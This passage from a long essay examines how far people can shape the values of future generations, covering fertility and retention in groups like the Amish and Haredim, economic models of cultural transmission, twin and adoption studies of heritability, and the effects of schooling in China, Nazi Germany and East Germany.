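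Vogl's *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* gives this account some support with data from 40 developing countries. The link between the size of people's families and the size of the families they grew up in breaks down when birth rates start to fall, and later grows stronger again. We would expect this if women at first look outside the family for an example, but Vogl attributes the pattern to a reversal in whether more-skilled or less-skilled people have more children.

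Boyd and Richerson argue that evolution left people willing to copy traits that reduce their number of descendants because learning from people other than one's parents is useful on average. Someone who moves to a new region and eats what the locals eat avoids being poisoned, and that benefit can outweigh the harm of sometimes picking up a habit that lowers reproduction. A value can therefore spread even if the people who hold it have few children. The couple's concern for animals might become common even if they have only one child, provided enough of that child's classmates adopt it.

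### When a strict group has more children

Birth rates matter more when a group keeps most of its children. Suppose a strict sect that forbids cruelty to animals makes up 5% of a population. Each generation of the sect has twice its own number of children, while everyone else only replaces themselves. Some of the sect's children leave, and those who do have families of ordinary size. If p is the sect's share and s the proportion of its children who stay, the share one generation later is

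p′ = 2sp / (1 + p).

The numerator counts the children who stay, and the denominator is the size of the whole new generation relative to the old one.

| Children who stay | Start | 1 generation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 16.3% | 22.4% | 29.3% | 60% |
| 60% | 5% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 0% |

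If retention drops from 80% to 60%, the sect's share of the population after five generations is two-thirds smaller. At 50% retention, its high birth rate only keeps its numbers constant, while the people who leave enlarge the rest of the population. Even at 80%, the sect levels off at 60% of the population, because a growing sect also produces more leavers, and at that point both groups grow at the same rate.

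The Amish, a Christian group in North America whose members travel by horse and buggy, do better than the sect. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their population at 421,200 in June 2026, with five or more children per family on average and at least 85% of children joining the church as adults. Five children per couple is 2.5 per parent, and 85% of 2.5 is about 2.1, so their numbers should slightly more than double each generation. They grew by 32% between 2017 and 2026, a rate that doubles the population about every 22 years, although growth in the latest year was only 2.5%. They are still about 0.1% of the population of the United States and Canada, and even if they kept doubling every 22 years, they would need more than a century to reach the 5% at which the sect starts.

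Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews in Israel are past that point. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) gives their number as 1.31 million, or 12.9% of the population, while *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives 1.45 million, or 14.3%. Regev and Miletzky estimate that Haredi women have 6.2 children on average and other Jewish women 2.3. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave, and about 1.5% of young people from other Jewish families join. Ignoring the joiners, each Haredi generation is about 2.7 times as large as the one before, compared with 1.6 times for the sect with 80% retention.

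Departures make a noticeable difference even here. According to Regev and Miletzky, net departures cut Haredi growth from 3.85% to 3.45% a year, which leaves the population about 14% smaller after forty years. In a separate projection to 2067, the Israel Democracy Institute also found that allowing for leavers and joiners lowered the number of Haredim by about 14%, from 6.78 million to 5.86 million. Falling birth rates could matter as much. If Haredi women go on having 6.2 children, Regev and Miletzky expect 5.13 million Haredim in 2065, or 23% of Israelis. If the average over the period is 5 children, they expect 3.8 million, or 18%. The official projection had been 32%.

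Israel's national-religious Jews show what happens when more children leave. In Pew Research Center's *4 facts about religious switching within Judaism in Israel*|

 survey of 591 Jewish adults, only about six in ten of those raised in this group still belonged to it. At that rate, a small group needs roughly 1.7 times the birth rate of everyone else just to hold its share. The Jewish Press (2017) reported on a study by Chotam, an organisation that campaigns for a larger public role for Judaism, which found that the group's share of the population had stayed flat despite its high birth rate, because so many of its young people left.

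Retention also changes over time. Tercatin reports in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* that about 13% of people raised Haredi and born between 1957 and 1961 have left. The figure falls to around 7.5% for those born over roughly the next two decades, then rises to 12.5% for those born between 1997 and 2001. Adar Anisman, who did the research, thinks fewer people left after the 1970s because the community had closed itself off.

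This makes very long projections doubtful. Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026) quotes a paper by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, who extended Bisin and Verdier's model of how parents pass on preferences and used it to simulate the world's population over ten generations. In their simulation, religious groups with many children and high retention became a larger share of the population and eventually made the total grow. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, likewise expect people from large families to keep birth rates up. But ten generations is at least two centuries, and the rate at which people leave Haredi communities nearly halved and then rose back within forty years.

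Membership is also an imperfect guide to values. Two-thirds of people who leave Haredi society still call themselves religious or traditional-religious, and fewer than one in five become secular, so those who leave keep many of their old values. Those who stay may change too. Cahaner and Malach found that Haredi women had 7.5 children on average in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023. A sect that forbids cruelty to animals could reach 29% of the population while its members gradually stopped caring about the rule.

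### How farming replaced foraging

Competition between groups can spread a way of life that few people want. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains the rise of agriculture this way. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived in a farming society.

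Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the switch to farming. The writer Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that a mistake requires a choice, and Stone Age people had no way to make one together. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future may still turn out well. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied does not count as an evolutionary future.

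Assadi also points out that competition can change what people value, so those who later get to choose will choose differently. His account of farming does not show how much this happened. If farmers already had different values from foragers, average values would have shifted as farmers took over the land, even if nobody changed their mind. Foragers who took up farming may instead have acquired new values from their new way of life. Archaeologists have a harder time learning what Stone Age farmers valued, such as whether they approved of obedience, than finding signs of malnutrition in their bones.

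Forager parents had plenty of influence over their descendants. A mother who taught her children to share meat, or led them away from the farmers, changed how they lived and probably what they cared about. But she had very little control, because even if she wanted her distant descendants to keep a forager's values, nothing she could do would reliably achieve that. If she taught those values well and her band refused to farm, its neighbours might drive it off its land. If the band took up farming, her descendants would grow up with fields to defend and grain to store.

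Such competition may have less control over people today. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this probably makes them less competitive. He also notes that constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious advantage. He suggests that technology now changes too fast for the most competitive institutions to displace the rest. They would have time to do so if technology stagnates and population growth pushes incomes back towards subsistence. He also considers ways of escaping competition altogether, such as a world government.

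### How much does selection explain?

Lewens gives selection a smaller role, arguing in *Cultural Selection* that practices can improve over generations without it. He finds a precedent in Darwin's account of morality. Darwin used natural selection to explain why people care for their children and why members of a tribe help each other, but he attributed their later sympathy for strangers to language, experience and reasoning. If Darwin was right, people may have come to care about animals partly because good arguments persuaded them.

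Lewens's main example is manioc, a poisonous root that the Tukanoan people of Amazonia make safe to eat. Their method includes waiting two days before baking it into bread. Other writers treat manioc as a model case of blind copying, in which people follow a recipe without knowing why it works. Lewens replies that blind copying cannot explain how anyone arrived at the recipe. He thinks people also used their judgement, and that a common taste for fermented food helped lead them to include the two-day wait.

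That taste is an example of cultural attraction, an idea associated with the anthropologist Dan Sperber. On this view, people mostly rebuild what they learn to fit what they already know and find natural, rather than copy it, so different versions drift towards the same form, called an attractor. In one experiment that Mesoudi describes, researchers passed made-up colour words along 30 separate chains of people, each of whom learned from the one before. All 30 chains ended up dividing colours much as real languages do. If values had attractors this strong, what any generation taught its children would matter little in the long run. But the experiments of this kind that Mesoudi lists concern colours, grammar, categories and bloodletting, not values. Real languages also show many exceptions to the colour pattern, so even a strong attractor doesn't fully determine the outcome.

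Mesoudi thinks selection and attraction are compatible, and expects their importance to vary with the subject. For example, people in many societies found bloodletting intuitive, but many of those societies later replaced it with surgery, which relies on unintuitive knowledge accumulated over a long time. He also allows for guided variation, in which people deliberately change what they have learned before passing it on.

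*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) deals specifically with values, starting from experiments on how something wanted as a means comes to be wanted as an end. In one, rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar. The researchers then made the sugar repellent by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the signal, so they had apparently come to want the signal for its own sake. Young children can come to want something by watching others. Plastic discs did not motivate a group of three- to five-year-olds until they saw other children receive them.

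Rigoli and Lennon think societies acquire values in both ways. A medieval serf whose lord punished disobedience might come to value obedience in itself. This would explain how societies could come to approve of hierarchy after they adopted farming. When circumstances change, people are rewarded for different things and gradually develop different values, though imitating the majority slows the change. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, labour was scarce and peasants could demand more from their landlords. Following several historians, Rigoli and Lennon say peasants then came to covet freedom, and cite the revolts of the following decades.

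The same revolts would have happened if peasants had always wanted freedom and the plague had only given them a chance of getting it, without changing their values. Rigoli and Lennon illustrate their framework with examples but have not tested it against rival explanations. The framework does account for values changing within a lifetime, which differences in birth rate cannot do.

Individuals play a larger part in learning by judgement or reward than in selection, but they don't necessarily have much more control over the outcome. Whoever first left manioc to sit for two days wanted safe bread, and a landlord who punished a serf wanted his share of the harvest, but neither was trying to decide what people would care about a century later.

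## How far can parents pass on their own values?

Many parents try to decide what future generations will care about, beginning with their own children. Economists have modelled how hard such parents would try and what effect that effort would have. Psychologists and geneticists have studied twins and adopted children to find out how much of the similarity between parents and children comes from upbringing and how much from genes.

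### How hard will parents try?

In the model that Bisin and Verdier published in 2001, everyone has one of two traits, which could be concern for animals and indifference to them. Each family has one parent and one child. A parent with trait i passes it on directly with probability dᵢ. Otherwise the child copies a random person, who has trait i with probability qᵢ, the trait's share of the population. The child therefore keeps the parent's trait with probability

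dᵢ + (1 − dᵢ)qᵢ.

Suppose 20% of people care about animals and directly persuade 60% of their children, while indifferent parents directly persuade 30% of theirs. A concerned parent's child ends up concerned with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%. An indifferent parent's child does so with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. The concerned share of the next generation is 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 24.8%. In general, writing q for qᵢ,

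q′ = q + q(1 − q)(dᵢ − dⱼ).

If these success rates never changed, concerned people would be a majority after five generations and 84% of the population after ten, and eventually nobody would be indifferent. Bisin and Verdier (2023) explain in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* that fixed rates lead to uniformity. In their own model, parents choose how hard to try, for example by spending more time with the child, moving to a like-minded neighbourhood or picking a different school. Parents judge the child's life by their own values, even if the child would be happy with others. Bisin and Verdier call this imperfect empathy.

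Effort makes a difference only when the child would otherwise have copied someone with the other trait. Parents in a large majority can relax, because their children will probably pick up the right trait from anybody. Parents in a small minority can't. If the cost of effort rises with its square, parents choose

dᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ΔVᵢ,

where ΔVᵢ is how much a parent with trait i minds having a child with the other trait. In the long run, the trait's share settles at ΔVᵢ / (ΔVᵢ + ΔVⱼ).

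Setting ΔV at 0.75 for concerned parents and 1.5 for indifferent ones gives the same rates of direct persuasion as before, 60% and 30%, so the concerned share again rises from 20% to 24.8%. But concerned parents now try less hard as their value spreads, while indifferent parents try harder. The concerned share stops growing when a third of people care about animals, because both groups then directly persuade half of their children, and both traits survive indefinitely.

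Oddly, the formula implies that a minority remains a minority only if its members mind less than the majority does when their children adopt the other group's value. If vegetarians were more upset by a meat-eating child than meat-eaters were by a vegetarian one, vegetarians would eventually outnumber them. That is hard to believe, perhaps partly because the model assumes that both groups need the same effort to pass on their values. Raising a vegetarian child is probably more work when most other families eat meat. The survival of minorities in the model also depends on parents trying less hard as their value becomes more common. If they tried harder instead, everyone could end up with the same value.

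Moderate values can do worse than extreme ones. Bisin and Verdier describe Wu and Zhang's version of the model, which has three groups. These might be vegans, committed meat-eaters and people who eat only well-treated animals. If parents at both extremes mind a child joining the opposite extreme at least twice as much as a child becoming moderate, they try harder than moderate parents to pass on their values, and the moderates eventually disappear.

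### Parents who think about their great-grandchildren

The parents in that model care about their child but not about later descendants. In Spiro's (2019) *Multigenerational Transmission of Culture*, parents care how all their descendants behave. Each parent has an ideal, such as a number of meatless days a week, and the child's ideal is a weighted average of what the parent does, with weight α, and what the rest of society does. Parents dislike departing from their own ideal and dislike their descendants departing from it, but they give each generation only β times as much weight as the one before.

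If we set society's behaviour at zero, every parent in Spiro's equilibrium acts at C times their own ideal, where

C = [1 − √(1 − 4βα(1 − α))] / [2βα(1 − α)].

C is always greater than 1, so parents behave more extremely than they would like. For example, if a mother's ideal is five meatless days a week in a society that eats meat every day, and α = 0.75 and β = 0.9, then C is about 1.27 and she goes without meat on 6.4 days. Her child's ideal is then 4.8 days, compared with 3.75 if she had followed her own ideal. Her child and grandchildren reason in the same way, so her great-grandchildren's ideal is still about 4.4 days, compared with 2.1 if everyone had followed their own ideal. The next five generations all eat meat less often than she wanted to.

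Parents exaggerate most when they and society have about equal influence. If society has nearly all the influence, a parent would have to behave very strangely to make any difference, so it isn't worth it. If the parent has nearly all the influence, the child will turn out similar anyway. With β at 0.9, parents overshoot their ideal by 52% when influence is split equally (α = 0.5), but by only 10% when either side has nine-tenths of it (α = 0.1 or 0.9).

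When parents exaggerate their values through their behaviour, they slow their family's drift towards the mainstream but don't stop it. They exaggerate less under social pressure, although they might be expected to exaggerate more to offset the pressure on their children. Two small groups that influence each other's children behave more extremely than a group facing a majority that doesn't respond to it. Yet the two groups seem to converge faster, because the children of both move towards the middle.

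Spiro's paper is theoretical, with no data on real families, and its model leaves out rebellion. In the model, a stricter parent always has a stricter child, so the father who searched school bags for ham sandwiches would have succeeded.

### How twins separate genes from upbringing

*Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* explains that much of the classic research on how childhood shapes people's politics relied on similarities between parents and children. These similarities don't show that upbringing shapes children's politics, because parents usually also pass on their genes to the children they raise.

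Twin studies compare identical twins, who have virtually the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the DNA that varies between people. Researchers divide the variation in a trait into three parts. A is the part that goes with genetic differences, or the heritability. C is the shared environment, meaning whatever else makes twins alike. E is everything that makes identical twins differ, including errors of measurement. In the simplest version,

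identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = A/2 + C,

so A is twice the difference between the two correlations.

Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes a study of 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of male twins, aged 33 on average, who reported how religious they were now and had been growing up. For current religiousness, the correlation was 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. The formulas give A = 2 × (0.62 − 0.42) = 40% for genes and C = 22% for the shared environment, while the researchers' fuller model gave 44% and 18%. For adolescence, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.59, and the fuller model gave 12% for genes and 56% for the shared environment. So growing up in the same home seems to have made the twins similarly religious as teenagers, but most of that effect had faded by their thirties.

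C (shared environment) measures neither parents' influence on their children nor their control over which values the children adopt. It includes the effects of schools, shared friends and the twins on each other, and it leaves out much of what parents do. If a strict father turned one twin into a vegetarian and the other into a butcher, his influence would count as unshared environment. If he made both twins hate the subject, his influence would count as shared environment, even though neither had adopted his value.

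The method also assumes that identical twins' experiences are no more similar than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait. If people treat identical twins more alike because they look alike, and this makes their values more alike, the formulas will overestimate the influence of genes. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying identical twins who grew up apart, but such twins are rare, and adoption agencies may have placed them in similar homes.

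Another assumption is that people choose partners without regard to the trait, but couples tend to agree about politics. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. When people choose partners similar to themselves, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variants, which makes upbringing look more important than it is. For example, if A is really 40% and C is 10%, but fraternal twins share 60% of the relevant variants, the formulas give 32% and 18%.

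Some genetic effects also depend on combinations of variants, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins often don't. That pushes the estimates the other way and can hide a real effect of upbringing. Kandler and colleagues therefore added parents and ordinary siblings to their analysis. Other researchers compare the children of twins. If a child's mother is an identical twin, the child is as closely related genetically to the mother's twin as to the mother, so a stronger resemblance to the mother suggests an effect of upbringing. *Annual Research Review* reports that studies of this general kind traced the link between parents' and children's anxiety mostly to the environment, and the link for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder mostly to genes.

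### What adoption adds

Adoptive parents share no more DNA with a child than strangers do, so any resemblance in values should come from upbringing. That inference depends on children moving in early and on agencies not matching them to similar families. In Sweden, where researchers had data on both sets of parents, *Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting* found that adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home mattered more for those whose biological mothers didn't vote.

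*It Runs in the Family* studied which Swedish adoptees stood for political office. The link with biological fathers was almost twice as strong as the link with adoptive fathers, while the link with mothers came mainly from adoptive mothers. But the correlation between adoptive parents was 0.53, compared with 0.18 between biological parents, so an analysis of one adoptive parent partly picks up the influence of the other. Voting and standing for office are also imperfect measures of values, because people do both for many other reasons.

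Critics of adoption studies object that agencies screen out unusual homes. Discover's *Some non-effects of adoption* quotes a comparison of 409 adoptive and 208 other families, in which one group of psychological problems varied 41% less among the adoptive parents. If adoptive parents' values also vary less, these studies could underestimate the effect of a very unusual home.

### What heritability does not tell us

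A heritability of 40% for concern for animals means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in concern within one population at one time, not that genes produce 40% of each person's concern. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance and environmental differences contribute 6, so heritability is 40%. If every school then adopts the same lessons about animals and environmental variance falls to 3, heritability rises to 57%, although nobody's genes have changed.

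High heritability doesn't limit how far a population's average values can move. American support for same-sex marriage rose far too quickly after 1996 for genetic change to explain. And if every parent in a country taught kindness equally well, a twin study would show no effect from the lessons, because they wouldn't contribute to the differences between families.

### Politics and personal values

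Conservatism is one of the values that researchers have studied most in twins. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* summarises the earlier results. In the Virginia 30,000, a study of twins and their relatives, heritability was 65% for men and 45% for women. Among twins raised apart in Minnesota, it was 56%. Another study, of people aged 9 to 75, found no sign of genetic influence before the age of 20 and clear signs afterwards. Teenagers may hold their parents' politics until they leave home and can choose their own friends and newspapers.

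Kandler and colleagues tested that idea on 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. They measured authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, convention and collective security, and social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups with one's own on top. Earlier studies had mostly put the numbers in these ranges:

| | Genes | Shared environment | Unshared environment and error |
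|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 30–50% | 10–30% | The rest |
| Social dominance | About 30% | About 10% | About 60% |

In the German families, genetic influence did not increase with age as expected. Authoritarianism instead became more affected by influences that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings, perhaps because the twins had the same friends or talked politics together. The three age groups were fairly small, though, and the study could not distinguish the effects of growing older from those of being born in different years.

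Kandler and colleagues also found that parents' upbringing had a significant effect on authoritarianism but not on social dominance. About 17% of the variation in authoritarianism arose because children inherited a disposition towards it and also grew up in a home that encouraged it, so this share can't be assigned to genes or upbringing alone. The researchers suspect that obedience and convention matter in everyday family life, especially in religious homes, while attitudes to other groups develop mostly outside the home. If they are right, the couple may have more success passing on a value that their family practises every day than one that comes up only in arguments about the news. However, the study used only four questions to measure each attitude, and the answers were not very consistent with one another.

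An earlier German study shows that the shared environment can consist largely of influences other than parenting. After correction for measurement error, the correlations for social dominance were 0.66 for identical twins and 0.62 for fraternal twins. The simple formulas would attribute 58% of the variation to the shared environment. When the researchers included the twins' parents, that estimate fell, and most of the remaining shared-environment effect was specific to the twins' generation.

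There is less evidence on broad personal values, such as caring for others or seeking power. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) notes that twin studies have found some genetic influences shared by values and personality. It also reports that a polygenic score for neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, predicted people's values. Psychologists often arrange personal values in a circle with opposing values facing each other, and the score's association with values rose on one side of the circle and fell on the other. A child might therefore inherit a temperament that makes some values more attractive, without inheriting any particular value.

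Some values may also pass on better than others. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* cites a study of 98 East German students and both of their parents, in which values about the welfare of others were more stable between generations than values about personal success and power. Concern for animals is probably a value of the first kind, which is mildly encouraging for the couple. But the study was small and didn't separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes.

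### Do parents pass on labels better than convictions?

Caplan's claim that they do began with religion, and the evidence on labels is strong. He cites a study of more than 7,000 adult Australian twins in which identical and fraternal twins were about equally likely to share a religion. By the formulas above, the shared environment then explains nearly all the variation in religious affiliation, and genes almost none. In the Virginia 30,000, too, people acquired their religious affiliation mainly through culture, while genes moderately influenced their attitudes and practices.

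The evidence that parents hardly affect conviction is weaker. Caplan relies partly on a study of almost 2,000 adult twins in Minnesota, which found that upbringing had small effects on interest in religious activities and none on interest in religious occupations. Interest in religious occupations is a poor measure of conviction, since many devout people don't want to be priests. In the study that Discover quotes, the shared environment still explained 18% of the variation in religiousness among men in their thirties, and 56% of the variation in how religious they had been as adolescents. The results were similar when internal and external religiousness were analysed separately, so the effect of upbringing faded for both.

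Adoption studies suggest that the claim does not extend well to politics. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes it covered, both parents influenced their children genetically and by other means. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism. The home environment parents provided had its largest effects on political orientation, which is partly a label, and on egalitarianism, which is a conviction.

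Measurement error may also explain part of the apparent gap. People can report their denomination with hardly any error, but a short questionnaire measures devotion or egalitarianism only roughly. That error counts as unshared environment, which makes the influence of upbringing look smaller than it is.

Parents may pass on conviction more by example than by instruction. Using an international survey, *Cultural transmission and religious belief* found that people whose mothers had visibly acted on their faith scored 0.44 points higher on a scale of religiosity, and those whose fathers had done so scored 0.55 points higher. The survey could not rule out that children of devout parents also inherit a religious temperament.

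It is also unclear whether parents who care more about passing something on succeed more often. In one survey of American parents, quoted on the web annotation site Hypothes.is, 35% said it was extremely or very important that their children share their religious views, compared with 16% for political views. Yet most parents passed on both their religious and their political affiliation, at similarly high rates. This fits poorly with Bisin and Verdier's model, in which parents succeed by trying. Parents may pass on their politics without trying, by living where people vote as they do.

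### What remains after three generations

In the same surveys, 82% of Protestant parents had a Protestant teenager, and 81% of Catholic parents had a Catholic one. Some of these teenagers would have identified with the same religion even without their parents' influence. If 40% of the people they might copy are Protestant, Bisin and Verdier's formula gives Protestant parents a direct success rate of (0.82 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 70%. For Catholic parents, with a share of 20%, the rate is 76%. The rate is slightly higher for the smaller group, as the model predicts, but the 40% and 20% shares are only rough.

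Suppose the couple and their descendants pass on the label "vegetarian" with the same 70% success rate, in a society where 5% of people are vegetarian. If the other 30% of children adopt the label at the society's 5% rate, each child has a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 71.5% chance of keeping it. The chance that it passes unbroken to a given great-grandchild is 0.715³, or about 37%. The real chance is probably lower, because many Americans change or leave their religion between 18 and 29, after the age at which the survey counted them.

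A difference in conviction fades faster. Suppose the couple are both 1 standard deviation more concerned about animals than average, and that this concern is 56% heritable, as conservatism was among the Minnesota twins who grew up apart. Genes alone would then produce a correlation of 0.28 between one parent and a child, and the couple's children would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. How much of the difference later generations keep depends on how the value is passed on.

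| Average concern above the mean, in standard deviations | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes only, partners chosen at random | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Parents' example only, partners chosen at random | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Parents' example only, partners as alike as in political values | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

In the first row, each new partner halves the family's difference from the mean. In the second row, children also pick up only 56% of their parents' average difference from the mean, so the persistence coefficient falls to 0.28. Genes preserve more of the difference because a grandchild can inherit variants whose effects never showed in the parent, whereas a value passed on only by example has to show in every generation. When people marry partners with similar values, the coefficient rises to 0.44.

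The second row may be too pessimistic, because grandparents can teach their grandchildren directly. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* put the same 27 questions to 1,905 students at an Australian university and 4,000 of their relatives and friends. Its results are consistent with both cultural and biological inheritance, so they don't show how much grandparents add. Even if the couple live to ninety, they will probably know their great-grandchildren only as small children.

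## How far can schools, states and media set the values of a generation?

The couple's great-grandchildren will probably spend ten years or more at school, reading books that strangers wrote. A government can give the same lessons to millions of children at once.

Mass teaching also avoids the dilution that limits families' influence. If schools teach concern for animals to a whole generation, the couple's children will marry people who had the same lessons, as did the friends they might copy instead of their parents.

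Suppose the lessons raise each generation's average concern by s standard deviations, and families and neighbours hand on a share r of the previous generation's gain. The total gain then settles at

s / (1 − r).

Suppose lessons add 0.15 to the share of each generation that holds a value (s), and half of the previous generation's gain carries over to the next (r = 0.5). The gain then grows from 0.15 in the first generation to 0.225 in the second, and eventually approaches 0.3. If a new government drops the lessons, half of the gain disappears in the next generation, and half of the remainder in the one after that. The best evidence about the effect of lessons comes from China, and Germany offers some evidence about how much carries over.

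### China's new politics textbooks

In the early 2000s the Chinese government rewrote its high-school politics course to teach students, among other things, that officials follow the rule of law and that China has its own kind of democracy. The word "election" appears twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one. An author of the new books predicted that they would "influence an entire generation of young people".

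Provinces switched to the new course in different years between 2004 and 2010. Each switch applied starting with the students who entered high school that year, so students one year ahead finished the old course. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. They measured how much attitudes differed between older and younger students from provinces that had switched in between, then subtracted the difference between students of the same ages from provinces that had not. The remainder should be the effect of the textbooks, unless something else affected exactly the same students at the same time.

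Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was rarer, considered China more democratic and were warier of free markets. These attitudes shifted by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations did not change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting in general.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, which show how many of the people who would otherwise have lacked a view came to hold it:

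persuasion rate = (share with the view after the lessons − share without the lessons) / (1 − share without the lessons).

The median persuasion rate was 8%. If 40% of students would have held a view anyway, persuading 8% of the rest raises the share to 44.8%. Other researchers had estimated rates of 3–8% for the American channel Fox News and 4–5% for Serbian radio in Croatia, although one estimate for a Russian television channel's messages against the pro-government party was 65%.

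The government did not achieve all of its aims. Students' sense of national identity hardly changed, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, perhaps because they thought it would slow economic growth. That is a bad sign for the couple, whose cause is similar, although the books gave the environment little emphasis. Students who took the new course were less likely to have invested in shares or bonds. There was no clear change in their political activity or in how often they worked with classmates from ethnic minorities.

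Cantoni and colleagues doubt that students just repeated what they took to be the right answer, because the survey asked for opinions in a format unlike an exam and the answers covered the whole scale. The new university entrance exam might have favoured students who already agreed with the new books, but science students, for whom the politics test counted for little, mostly changed in the same way. Only 18.6% of students answered the online survey, though a paper follow-up with a 78% response rate gave results in the same direction on eight of twelve measures. A larger limitation is that even the oldest students had left school only four years earlier.

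### Nazi schooling and later antisemitism

The effects of Nazi schooling have had much longer to fade. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 Germans in 264 towns and cities. It classifies people as committed antisemites if they scored 6 or 7 out of 7 on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

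About 3.6% of other Germans met this definition, and the share was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s. The difference fell to 3.9 points when Voigtländer and Voth compared that cohort only with other people born before 1950, because later generations are less antisemitic. Men born in the 1920s were an exception, as they were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died.

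The regime was most successful where people already agreed with it. Being born in the 1930s raised a person's chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4.3 percentage points in towns where antisemitic parties had won no votes between 1890 and 1912, and the estimates imply an increase of about 8.3 points where those parties had averaged 10% of the vote.

Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and youth organisations largely by elimination. Radio subscriptions, cinema seats and Nazi party membership varied from town to town, but these differences did not help predict the extra antisemitism. Schools taught racial hatred everywhere, so there is no town without Nazi schooling to use as a comparison. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which may have affected them in other ways. Those experiences alone would not explain why the effect was larger in towns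 with a history of antisemitic voting.

About nine in ten Germans born in the 1930s did not meet this strict definition by the time of the surveys. But in towns where many of this cohort were committed antisemites, people born after 1975 were also more antisemitic than the town's earlier voting would predict. In an earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth reported evidence that parents passed such attitudes to their children. The regime may therefore have influenced people born thirty years or more after it fell.

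### East and West Germany after reunification

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist government that redistributed a great deal of income. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) found that after reunification they favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest, and the paper predicted that it would disappear within one to two generations.

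The gap between East and West Germans has so far lasted better than that. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, asked in 1997, 2002 and 2017 whether the state should provide financial security for five groups, such as the sick and the unemployed. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say it should. On four of the five questions, most of the narrowing between 1997 and 2017 had happened by 2002.

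The gap on support for the sick, for example, fell from 11.3 points in 2002 to 9.8 in 2017, a decline small enough to be due to chance. About 87% of the gap remained after those fifteen years, which implies an r of about 0.75 over a thirty-year generation. If the gap kept shrinking by the same number of points each year, it would close 98 years after 2017, but at a constant r it would still be about 4 points then. An r of 0.75 is well above the 0.28 to 0.5 that a single family might achieve alone, as we would expect when spouses and neighbours mostly share the attitude.

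Between 2002 and 2017, individual eastern and western Germans did not, on average, converge significantly in their views on how much the state should do. The gap narrowed mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Even among Germans born after reunification, those with eastern parents want more from the state than those with western parents, wherever they live now.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of schools. Teachers praised communism, but NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* notes that East Germans may also have become used to a large state. Higher unemployment in the east accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the east-west gap in 1997. Critics add that the two halves of Germany already differed before the division, and that people who left the east before 1961 may have differed from those who stayed. The effect is larger among people who spent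 longer under communism, which partly answers these objections.

### When schooling backfires

After the First World War, several American states barred the German language from their schools to assimilate the children of German immigrants. Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, found that the bans had the opposite effect. German Americans who had gone to school under a ban were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, more likely to marry within their ethnic group, and more likely to give their own children distinctly German names. These choices are better evidence about values than most questionnaires, which people may answer to please the researcher.

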